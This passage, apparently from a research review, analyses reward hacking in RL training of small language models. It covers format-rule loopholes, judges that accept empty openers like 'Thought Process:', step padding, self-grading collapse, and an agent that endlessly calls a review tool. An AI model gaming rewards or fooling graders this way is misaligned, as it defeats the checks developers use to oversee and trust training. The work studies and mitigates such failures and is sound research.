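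Researchers therefore have to trade accuracy against independence when choosing metrics. He et al. point out that the quality-estimation models and metrics that agree best with people were trained largely on the same human ratings, so optimising for one may inflate scores on another. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this metric interference and discusses earlier findings that neural metrics overestimate systems that use such metrics to select translations. xCOMET, for example, gave 97.90 out of 100 to a Korean translation when the task called for Chinese. Without the rule assigning the minimum score to wrong-language outputs, xCOMET could have hidden the failure that WALAR was meant to fix.

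BLEURT scores revealed the hacking in He and colleagues' experiments, but BLEURT can be hacked too. They cite *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) for a similar failure when BLEURT itself was the training target. BLEURT might therefore miss the hacking of a different reward.

A common precaution is to use one metric for selection and several others for evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), which selected among a model's translations without training it, used one quality-estimation model for selection and five reference-based metrics for evaluation. People also rated the translations, but only for English–Japanese, one of seven language pairs. Human ratings covered two of eight translation directions in He and colleagues' study and two of 1,414 in Liu and colleagues'. In these two training studies, people compared the starting model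 with the repaired one, so the evidence for the hacking itself comes from automatic metrics and the researchers' own reading of the outputs.

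## Ablations of rewards that combine format and correctness

Tasks with known answers don't need a learned quality score, since a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. Developers of small models still tend to add other rewards to this check. The most common is a format reward, which the model might earn by putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Some developers also reward a suitable length, or phrases such as "Step 1" that suggest careful reasoning.

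A format reward trains the policy to put its answer where the parser will look. It also gives the policy something to learn from when it rarely answers correctly. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to read a word problem about a sequence of decisions, such as how much stock to order each week, and write a program that computes the best plan. The untrained model solved 9.1% of their benchmark. At that rate, 68% of groups of four answers contain no correct one, and the policy learns nothing from those groups if only correctness is rewarded. A small reward for programs that run trains the policy to favor them over programs that crash.

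The drawback is that the policy can earn this reward without solving the problem.

### Loopholes in a format rule

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, list the loopholes that their policy found. They trained another 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The prompt asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and a conclusion about each islander inside another. Under early versions of the format rule, the policy did the following:

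- It skipped the reasoning and answered directly.
- It put its reasoning inside the answer section.
- It guessed several times without reasoning.
- It added irrelevant text to the answer.
- It arranged a correct answer in a way that the parser couldn't extract.
- It went back to reasoning after it had already answered.
- It filled the reasoning section with a copy of the question, or with a placeholder such as "thinking process here".

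All of these count as invalid outputs here because they break the prompt's instructions. The unreadable correct answer looks more like a formatting mistake than an exploit, since an answer the parser can't extract would normally earn no reward.

Xie and colleagues tightened the rule each time they noticed a new loophole. In the final version, each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning section must contain genuine reasoning, and the conclusion must be readable and easy to extract. They enforce the layout with regular expressions, which can detect a missing tag or a stock phrase but not whether a paragraph of plausible sentences has anything to do with the puzzle.

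An output scores +1 if its format is right and −1 if not. The answer then scores +2 if it is fully correct, −1.5 if it is wrong and −2 if it is missing or unreadable. A well-formed correct output totals 3, and a well-formed wrong one −0.5. The code checks the answer only after the format has passed, so a malformed output can't receive the +2 and always ranks below a well-formed wrong answer.

Xie and colleagues call the result "nearly unhackable". They base this on watching the outputs during training and closing the loopholes they saw, not on a controlled comparison. The policy still learned under the strict rules, and its average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. But as training went on, Chinese words began to appear in its English answers, and answers containing them tended to score lower. None of the listed rules covers language, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a reward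 should penalize mixing languages. Liu and colleagues' translation reward closed a similar gap with its language gate.

### How much a program that runs should earn

Few studies of small models vary only the weight of a format reward. Zhou and colleagues did so with five weights. They first fine-tuned the model on 113,000 worked examples, which raised its score from 9.1% to 34.1%. They then ran GRPO on about 8,100 problems with four answers per problem. The maximum reward was 1. A program received the format weight if it ran and returned a suitable type of value, and the remainder if the value was correct.

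The benchmark has 90 easy problems and 42 hard ones. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of problems solved, and the totals match the reported averages.

| Format weight | Easy problems solved (of 90) | Hard problems solved (of 42) | All problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36 | 9 | 34.1 |
| 0 | 42 | 13 | 41.7 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 14 | 52.3 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 17 | 58.3 |
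| 0.3 | 56 | 15 | 53.8 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 16 | 48.5 |

The evidence that a small format reward helps is stronger than the evidence that a large one hurts. The gap between weights of 0 and 0.2 is 22 problems, or 2.7 standard errors if the results are independent. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 is 13 problems, or 1.6 standard errors. The table gives only one result for each weight, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. It also uses the same benchmark as the paper's main results, so the best figure may be slightly too high.

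Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline at high weights to reward hacking. They say the policy got the easy part of the reward by writing simple programs that ran, instead of doing the complex reasoning that a correct answer requires. They don't print an example or report how common such programs were. The table also fits this explanation poorly. A policy that had stopped doing complex reasoning should decline most on hard problems, but 12 of the 13 problems lost between weights of 0.2 and 0.5 were easy. Even the highest weight gave better results than no format reward.

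GRPO's arithmetic suggests a less dramatic explanation. The format weight cancels in groups with no correct answer, which may be why a weight of only 0.05 brought much of the improvement. In other groups its size matters. Suppose that one of four programs is correct, two run but return the wrong value, and one crashes. Their advantages are:

| Format weight | Correct | Runs, wrong value | Crashes |
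|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.05 | +1.73 | −0.54 | −0.66 |
| 0.2 | +1.69 | −0.39 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

At a weight of 0.5, training stops discouraging the wrong programs in this group and discourages crashes as strongly as it reinforces the correct program. The policy would then learn correctness more slowly without necessarily writing simpler code. The share of programs that ran at each weight would help distinguish the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues report it only for their final model (85.7%).

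They checked the final model's correct answers and found that in 8.0% of them, the program had set up the problem incorrectly but still produced the right number. Matching answers doesn't catch these errors, so these programs earn the full reward at any weight.

### What happens with more components

The number of reward terms is harder to test than the weight of one term, because adding a term usually changes the weights of the others too. *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, compares three sets of terms. Pradipta applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B without supervised fine-tuning, using 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K, and tested each trained model on about 1,300 others.

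| Reward | Weights | Accuracy (%) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4 | 287 |
| With length and repetition | Accuracy 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05 | 22.8 | 412 |
| With a reasoning bonus as well | Accuracy 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05, reasoning 0.1 | 29.9 | 385 |

All three rewards gave an output zero if its tags were wrong. Nearly every output from the trained models had the right tags, so the failures were valid outputs with poor content. When the reward included the length and repetition terms, three of five runs collapsed into long answers with almost no content. Pradipta calls this reward hacking and attributes it to conflict among the terms.

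The length term alone may be enough to explain it. With $\ell$ for the length of an answer in tokens and $p$ for the smaller of $\ell/500$ and 1, the term is

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0.8+\tfrac12(1-\cos \pi p) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\[2pt] -0.1-\tfrac25(1+\cos \pi p) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

For a wrong answer, this term rises from −0.9 at zero length to −0.1 at 500 tokens. After multiplication by its weight of 0.1, the gain is only 0.08, compared with 0.8 for accuracy. But when all the answers in a group are well formed, equally repetitive and wrong, GRPO's normalization cancels this weight, just as it cancels a small format weight, and the longer answers are strongly reinforced. If the policy is right 20% of the time, 26% of groups of six contain no correct answer, and each of these groups trains it to write longer answers.

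The repetition term was supposed to prevent exploitation of the length term. It measures the share of an answer's three-word sequences that are unique. An answer that repeats one sentence loses points, but rambling text with varied wording doesn't.

The reasoning bonus rewarded words such as "First" and "Next", up to three per answer. With the bonus, nearly all outputs contained such words, compared with 64.9% under the simple reward. The bonus can't have improved accuracy much, because the simple reward did far better without it. The thesis reports that outputs with these words were correct about 48% to 52% of the time under every reward. But if nearly all outputs contained them, that accuracy should be close to the overall accuracy of 29.9%. At least one of these figures is probably wrong or averaged in a different way.

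This is a student thesis on one small model and one dataset, and it needs replication, but it has more runs per reward (five) than most of the published studies here. The contrast between a steady simple reward and three collapses out of five is therefore worth taking seriously. It doesn't establish that every extra component does harm, since the third reward has the most components and did better than the second. Pradipta also reduced the format weight when he added the other terms, and never tested the length term by itself. The learning rate was 125 times the one Xie and colleagues used, which may have made collapse more likely, although the simple reward trained steadily at the same rate.

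The averages also combine runs that collapsed with runs that didn't. If the three collapsed runs had scored zero, the other two would have averaged 57%, which is better than the simple reward. The collapsed runs probably scored more than zero, but we can't tell from an average of 22.8% whether the extra terms did any harm in the other two.

Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, describe a different failure. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to read a résumé and return a score and a decision to select or reject the candidate. The reward was a weighted sum of four parts, covering the decision, the score, the candidate's skills and their experience. In early experiments with harsher penalties, training was unstable and the model became far too negative about candidates. They call this reward hacking and say they solved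 it with milder penalties and gentler training settings.

The paper gives no figures for the failed runs, so readers cannot tell whether the reward rose while decisions got worse, as reward hacking requires, or whether the training simply failed. An unfair rejection in the right format is also a valid but wrong output.

Their final reward gives the decision +2 for a correct selection, 0 for a correct rejection, −1 for a wrong selection and −2 for a wrong rejection. If $q$ is the probability that a candidate is qualified, selecting earns $3q-1$ on average and rejecting earns $-2q$. To maximize this part of the reward alone, the policy should select anyone with more than a 20% chance of being qualified. A penalty table like this can create a strong bias even when each entry looks reasonable. Harsher penalties for wrong selections would have pushed the policy towards rejection.

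The test results can't show whether the final values fixed the problem. Accuracy on 104 résumés rose from 89.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 91.4% after GRPO. The difference is two résumés, both from unqualified candidates whom the earlier model had selected. This change goes against the direction the decision reward favours, so it could easily be chance. Jain and colleagues also generated the résumés from templates and rules, which makes them a weak guide to real applications.

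### Penalties for answers in the wrong section

Developers have proposed stricter rules than a plain sum for combining the parts of a reward. Testing one properly requires training the same model twice on the same parts, once with the sum and once with the stricter rule. Li and colleagues made this comparison in their brevity experiment, and the stricter rule did far better. The evidence for the next three designs is less direct.

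Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, kept the summed reward and added penalties to it. Their models answered multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with reasoning in one tagged section and a letter in another. Some outputs put only the answer in the reasoning section. For a patient with itchy eyes, for example, one output named the correct eye drops there without giving a reason for choosing them. Other outputs put the whole explanation before the reasoning section.

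The reward starts with +1 for a correct, well-formed answer, 0 for a wrong but well-formed one and −1 for one that is both wrong and malformed. The printed rule has no value for an answer that is correct but malformed, although this is the case that a format penalty most needs to settle. Two penalties then apply:

- For a premature answer, a small neural network compares the reasoning section with phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the reward falls by half the similarity score.
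- For misplaced text, the reward falls by a fixed amount if too many words come before the reasoning section.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same dataset and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows accuracy and the share of outputs that the detectors flagged, both in percent.

| Model | Same dataset, accuracy | Same dataset, flagged | Other dataset, accuracy | Other dataset, flagged |
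|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, untrained | 41 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, without penalties | 41 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2, with penalties | 42 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 10 | 60 | 12 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5, without penalties | 34 | 23 | 19 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5, with penalties | 40 | 5 | 19 | 20 |

The penalties seem to have helped Qwen, whose flagged outputs fell sharply on both datasets without a loss of accuracy. Llama's flagged outputs fell on the familiar dataset but rose slightly on the other, where its accuracy also dropped. With 200 questions per test, the Llama differences could be due to chance.

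The untrained Qwen model scored 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its errors must therefore have been failures to answer in the accepted form, and some of the later gain in accuracy probably reflects better formatting.

The flagged rate comes from the same detectors as the penalties, so a policy could lower it either by reasoning properly or by revealing the answer in words that the detectors don't recognise. Independent checks don't show which happened. Tarek and Beheshti had two judge models rate outputs for reward hacking, and the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.00, either because they disagreed or because nearly all the outputs got the same rating. Human raters preferred the trained Llama model's outputs to the untrained model's, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalties. The comparison with models trained without penalties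 is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes those models mainly as products of supervised fine-tuning but also says that their training included reinforcement learning.

### The minimum of several checks

When the reward is the minimum of its parts, a high score on one part can't make up for a low score on another, as it still can in a sum with penalties. Wang, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, used a minimum to train 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that play game characters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models sometimes wrote overlong replies, copied their earlier lines, or didn't mark actions in a way that let the game separate them from speech.

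A reply earns a reward of 1 if it passes three checks and 0 otherwise. The format check requires the correct marks for actions. The length check requires between 1 and 100 characters of speech. The diversity check compares each sentence in the reply with the character's earlier sentences, and fails the reply if the two-character sequences shared by any pair make up more than 40% of all those found in either sentence.

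When the checks are yes-or-no, taking the minimum means a reply earns the reward only if it passes every check. This can leave a weak policy with nothing to learn from, but the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model already passed most checks. In a test with characters from the game, it scored 77% on length and 88% on diversity. If its failures were independent and formatting errors were rare, about two thirds of its replies would earn the reward, and about 95% of groups of eight replies would contain both passes and failures.

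After GRPO, the score on the length test rose to 100% and the score on the diversity test to 98%. These tests use nearly the same rules as the reward, so they mainly show that training optimised the reward. The more independent scores barely changed. Consistency with the character's description went from 90.9 to 90.6, and a judge model's score for language quality went from 97.6 to 98.8. The 4-billion-parameter model's consistency fell from 86.8 to 84.7, which is similar to the variation between test runs.

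The diversity check ignores sentences of fewer than five characters and gives full marks to a reply that contains nothing longer, so a policy could earn the full reward by giving the same two-character reply every time. The policy doesn't seem to have exploited this loophole, since nearly all replies passed the length test, which fails Chinese replies of fewer than 15 characters. It probably wrote very short replies too rarely at the start for training to reinforce them.

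The KuaiRP developers describe the minimum as a "no-shortcut" mechanism, but they only compared models before and after training and didn't test the minimum against a sum. A sum might have worked just as well, because the three checks don't conflict and the reward has no quality score that could outweigh a broken rule.

### A product with format left outside

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. They wanted the policy to reason at length only when a question needs it, so each output starts with a decision about whether to reason. Their reward is

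$$R = 0.9\,\big(R_{\text{judge}}\times R_{\text{think}}\times R_{\text{answer}}\big) + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the decision to reason matches a label for the question's difficulty, and $R_{\text{answer}}$ measures whether the answer is correct. Gemini checks the reasoning for logic, factual support and consistency with the answer, and $R_{\text{think}}$ is the share of these checks that it passes. If the policy skips the reasoning on a hard question, the product is zero even when the answer is correct.

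This design can still reward shortcuts, although Shu and colleagues say it eliminates such rewards. A correct answer whose reasoning passes only one of the three checks still earns a third of the product's maximum value. Format is scored outside the product, so a well-formed output with a wrong answer earns 0.1. A malformed output that is otherwise right earns 0.9, more than the 0.7 for a well-formed correct answer whose reasoning fails one check. A gate on format would prevent the invalid output from scoring higher than the valid one.

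In an ablation with the 8-billion-parameter model, using the thinking reward along with the answer reward improved results on four reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.2 points over using the answer reward alone. This is evidence that judging the reasoning helps, at least on those benchmarks. The ablation doesn't show whether multiplying the scores helps, because adding them might have produced the same gain.

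## Reports of training runs that failed under a language-model judge

The reward in SAIL-RL depended partly on Gemini's checks of the reasoning. Several research groups were trying to improve a model when a training run went wrong, and they discovered from the outputs that language-model judges like this had accepted nonsense.

Such reports give little idea of how common a failure is. Many describe a single run, researchers are more likely to write up a striking failure than a dull one, and failures they don't notice go unreported.

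### Replies with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each output with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. During training, the average output length fell below 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply.

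They then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. Its entire reply was "Thought Process:" for 94.26% of them and one of twelve similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", for another 5%. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

The replies are invalid because they contain no answer. Ordinary solutions often begin with the same phrases, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop early. The run's KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, was again too weak to prevent the failure.

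To see how widespread the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten replies with no content, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", submitted as answers to questions from five benchmarks. Every acceptance is an error. The table also gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

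| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average (%) | Highest rate for one reply on one benchmark (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with people more closely than the 7-billion-parameter one, but it accepted five times as many empty replies. A developer who chose between them by agreement with people on ordinary answers would have picked the worse reward. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12.4% of such replies on average, but on one mathematics benchmark it accepted 57.7% of replies that were just a blank space. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

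Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference answer, ignoring the reply. They saw Claude do this occasionally. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which supports this explanation. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation can't cover every case.

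Asking the judge to reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The prompt's instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions was not enough either.

An empty reply can do harm even if the judge accepts it only 13% of the time. It is a poor choice on questions the policy usually gets right, but when every honest attempt at a question fails, it can earn the only reward in the group, and training will reinforce it. Zhao and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Huang and colleagues, *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025), in which model-based graders of mathematics accepted empty symbols and nonsense as correct.

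### A judge retrained to reject openers

To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of the exploit. They started with 160,000 existing graded answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as wrong. A typical example is the statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average". None of the ten test replies appeared in this data.

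After fine-tuning on the combined set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average and 2.9% at worst. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the original 160,000 examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on those examples alone, accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% at worst. The added sentences mattered mainly for the worst cases, which are the ones a policy would find.

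Zhao and colleagues do not report training a policy against the new judge, which is the larger gap in the evidence. They tested the judge on ten fixed replies, whereas training generates thousands of variations and reinforces those that score well. A simpler precaution would be to give zero reward to any output without an extractable final answer. All thirteen of the policy's stock replies would have received zero under this rule, whatever the judge's verdict.

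### Solving a different problem

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that they needed such a gate when they tried to train a mathematics policy without known answers. Their scorer was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, fine-tuned on a larger model's labels to grade solutions. This report therefore classes it as a reward model, although it writes its verdicts in words, as a judge does. They made three versions. One gave only a final yes or no, another also gave a verdict on each step, and the third explained each verdict.

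The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. Training failed with all three versions of the judge when the final verdict alone set the reward. With the two versions that checked individual steps, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. With the third, training went smoothly until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell to nearly zero.

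One printed output shows what the policy had learned. The task was to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop, and the correct answer is 204. The policy correctly calculates a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour but gives that as the final answer. It then adds an unrelated exercise, multiplying a two-number matrix by −½, and solves it correctly. The scorer gave the whole output 1.0. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the scorer had graded the added problem instead of the real one.

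This output is invalid in the same way as the translation with added drinking advice. But the policy may have lost less mathematical ability than its near-zero accuracy suggests. If the test's parser read the last boxed answer in each output, the added problem would cause even a correct first attempt to be marked wrong.

The fix was to give zero reward to any output that didn't contain exactly one answer section and one boxed answer, with nothing after the answer section. With this rule, the version of the judge that explained its verdicts worked well as a reward. The policy's average accuracy over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem, was 45.2%, compared with 34.6% before reinforcement learning and 41.4% after training on exact matches with the known answers.

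The gate worked because the exploit was obvious from the form of the output. It couldn't stop a policy from getting the scorer to accept a wrong answer in the right format, but evidently that didn't happen on a damaging scale in these runs.

### Rewards that depend on the number of steps

Rahman and colleagues also tried to use the verdicts on individual steps. With $k$ correct steps out of $n$, and $y$ equal to 1 if the final verdict is yes and 0 if it is no, one version of the reward for a well-formed output was

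$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The policy learned to pad its solutions with steps too simple to get wrong. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with the same correct answer. Some of the added steps only restated the question.

Suppose one of a solution's five steps is wrong, so its step share is 0.8. Adding fifteen trivial correct steps raises the share to 0.95 and the reward by 0.06. That increase is small compared with the 0.6 for the verdict, but when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the step share. GRPO then scales up that difference, just as it does with a small format weight.

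Padding also appeared when a method used step verdicts to decide which parts of a solution to reinforce or discourage. As solutions got longer, the scorer marked few steps as wrong, so the verdicts stopped separating good steps from bad ones.

Another reward led the policy to do the opposite and put its whole solution inside a single pair of step tags. This reward gave each step $+1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if wrong, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. It then normalised these values across all the steps in the group and credited each step with its own value plus those of the steps after it.

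A group of two fully correct solutions, one with ten steps and the other with one, shows why. The ten short steps earn 0.1 each and the single long one earns 1, so the mean over all eleven steps is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.26. Each short step is below the mean, so the ten normalised values, summed from the beginning of the solution, come to −3.16, while the single step gets +3.16. Training therefore discourages the opening of the ten-step solution, even though it is correct. This part had a weight of 0.2 in the total, so the gap between the two solutions was still about 1.3.

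Neither exploit necessarily produces invalid outputs, because a solution that is padded or written in a single block can still be correct and follow every stated rule.

### A policy that grades itself

A small team may not have a separate judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade its own solutions to GSM8K problems. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. The policy and the grader shared the same weights, so training the policy also changed the grader.

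In Rentschler and Roberts's training runs under a language-model judge, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, and six runs closely tracked runs trained on the true answers. When they continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and many repetitions of the final answer.

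Keeping the grader's weights fixed didn't reliably help. With a frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 model as the grader, accuracy also peaked and then declined. Averaging the rewards from four graders, three of them frozen models from other developers, made the reward curve smoother but ended in the same collapse, because the policy had found wording that most of the graders accepted. Adding graders helps only if their errors differ, as with held-out metrics.

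Giving the grader a few correct answers was much more effective. In one run, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the grader's prompt for 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. They think the known answers keep the grader's standard of correctness from shifting.

Also, only the grader's prompt showed which problems came with an answer, so the policy couldn't learn to be accurate on those and persuasive on the rest. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose that persuasive wording raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.999 when the grader has no answer to compare with. The reward rises by 0.10. If the grader does have the answer and gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.0001, the reward is 9.1 lower than at 0.90. Over 100 problems with one known answer, the 99 gains total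 10.3, and the single loss cancels most of that. With ten known answers, the losses would be about ten times the gains. If the reward were the plain probability, one known answer in 100 would reduce the total by only 0.9, against gains of 9.8.

These probabilities are invented for illustration, and the experiment didn't test the explanation. The evidence for the stabilising effect is stronger than the account of the collapse alone, because it comes from a direct comparison between otherwise similar runs. The effect might not hold with much longer training, or on a task where people can't write down a single correct answer.

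Rentschler and Roberts also describe a case in which training with a grader worked better than training with an exact check of the final answer. They put the correct answer in the policy's prompt during training and replaced it with a random one at test time. Policies trained on exact matches could earn reward by copying the answer, and they learned to justify whatever answer they were given. When the grader instead judged whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the trained policy was over 80% accurate even with a random answer in its prompt.

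### An agent that reviewed an empty slide deck

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make business presentations. The model had up to 35 turns and in each one called one of 14 tools, such as those for searching the web, creating a slide or reviewing the deck. The quality score had six parts, three of which used a language model. For one of those three, a language model tried to guess the original assignment from the finished slides.

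After 200 steps of GRPO, the agent completed 95.8% of 48 test assignments, with an average quality score of 0.724. The untrained model completed 70.8%. By step 300, the agent completed none. It took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides.

Each action's reward was the change in the deck's quality, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded. The review tool always reported success, even for an empty deck, so 35 reviews earned 0.35. The language-model scores did not contribute to the failure, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to the 0.01 bonus, the lack of a KL penalty, and the use of only two samples per prompt.

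With two samples per group, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference between them. When one sample is a review and the other attempts a slide, the review gets +1 if the attempt fails and −1 if the slide is superb. If attempts fail more than half the time, training favours reviews, even if a successful slide would score much higher.

The training log suggests that the bonus wasn't the main cause. The training reward also gave −2 for a tool call that the code couldn't parse and −1 for one that failed. The average reward climbed from −0.95 to about −0.1, which is far too much for bonuses of 0.01 to explain. The highest reward in any period was 0.000, and every minimum and maximum is a multiple of one sixteenth to the precision given, as they would be if each were an average of 16 whole-number rewards. If the rewards were whole numbers, they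 barely distinguished a useful action from a pointless one, and the policy mainly learned to avoid penalties. Removing the bonus wouldn't fix that, because a review could still never fail. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam suggest that tools which change nothing should incur a penalty or earn less with each use, which would address the problem under either explanation.

### Telling hacking from collapse in the logs

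Zhao and colleagues call their run "collapsed", and Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe theirs as both reward hacking and mode collapse. A rising reward is the sign of hacking. The table compares these runs with two others from *ScalePRM*, one that rewarded each answer for matching the most common of 16 answers to the same problem and one that gave rewards at random.

| Run | Reward | Result on test problems |
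|---|---|---|
| Judge comparing outputs with reference answers | Judge accepts about 90% of final replies | Almost every reply is a stock opener |
| Trained scorer without a format gate | Rises to 1.0 | Accuracy near zero |
| Agreement among 16 answers | Reaches its maximum | Collapses after 150 steps into identical wrong answers |
| Policy grading itself | Keeps rising | Accuracy falls sharply |
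| Slide agent | Rises from −0.95 to about −0.1 | No slides |
| Coin flips | Averages half the maximum, whatever the policy does | Accuracy stays at about 30% |

The random reward is a useful control because the policy could not exploit it. Accuracy neither rose nor fell, so training on an uninformative score was not enough to ruin this policy. This makes it more likely that exploitable scores caused the other failures.

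None of these runs is a plain training collapse by that test. The length and KL curves of Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish hacking from collapse on their own, because short outputs and a policy far from its starting point would fit either explanation. The judge's 90% acceptance rate identifies their run as hacking.

The slide agent's run shows that the trend in the reward matters more than its level. The reward climbed for a long time and kept climbing after the agent stopped making slides. Someone who saw only the last few hundred steps, when the reward was just below zero and the agent repeated one action, might reasonably conclude that the optimiser had failed. The reward was about −0.6 around the best checkpoint, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have picked one that made no slides.

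Other curves were less helpful. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the varied rewards at step 300 as a sign that the agent was still exploring, but testing showed that the variety was left over from the untrained model. The GRPO loss oscillated within a narrow band throughout, as they say it also would in a successful run. Short trials can mislead too. With the *ScalePRM* scorer that gave only a final verdict, a 300-step trial without the format gate would have ended about 100 steps before the failure.

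## Comparisons across model sizes

The policies in these failed runs had between 4 and 7 billion parameters, so the runs can't show whether a much smaller or larger policy would have behaved differently. There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction.

A weaker policy has fewer legitimate ways to raise its score, so an easily earned reward for format or brevity influences its training more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, for example, the same small weight on a faulty reward was safe for a 4-billion-parameter model but not for a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

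A stronger policy may find exploits that a weaker one would miss. In early reinforcement-learning experiments, agents with more capacity, finer control over their actions or longer training often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true score than weaker agents. Sometimes the true score dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

### Small models and length

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, belongs to a group of methods called direct alignment algorithms. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two alternatives, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of the penalty weight $\beta$, each corresponding to a different KL budget. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

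As the KL budget grew, win rates rose and then fell, much as gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With loose budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models' win rates peaked after a quarter of the training data. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. With the same values of $\beta$, it moved much further from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model overoptimised less, and hardly at all with IPO.

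Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much the policies relied on length. A policy trained this way has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that training has made more probable:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For each model, they fitted a straight line predicting the logarithm in this formula from answer length, and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variance that length explains. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it explained more under a tight KL budget at every model size. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on simple features of the data.

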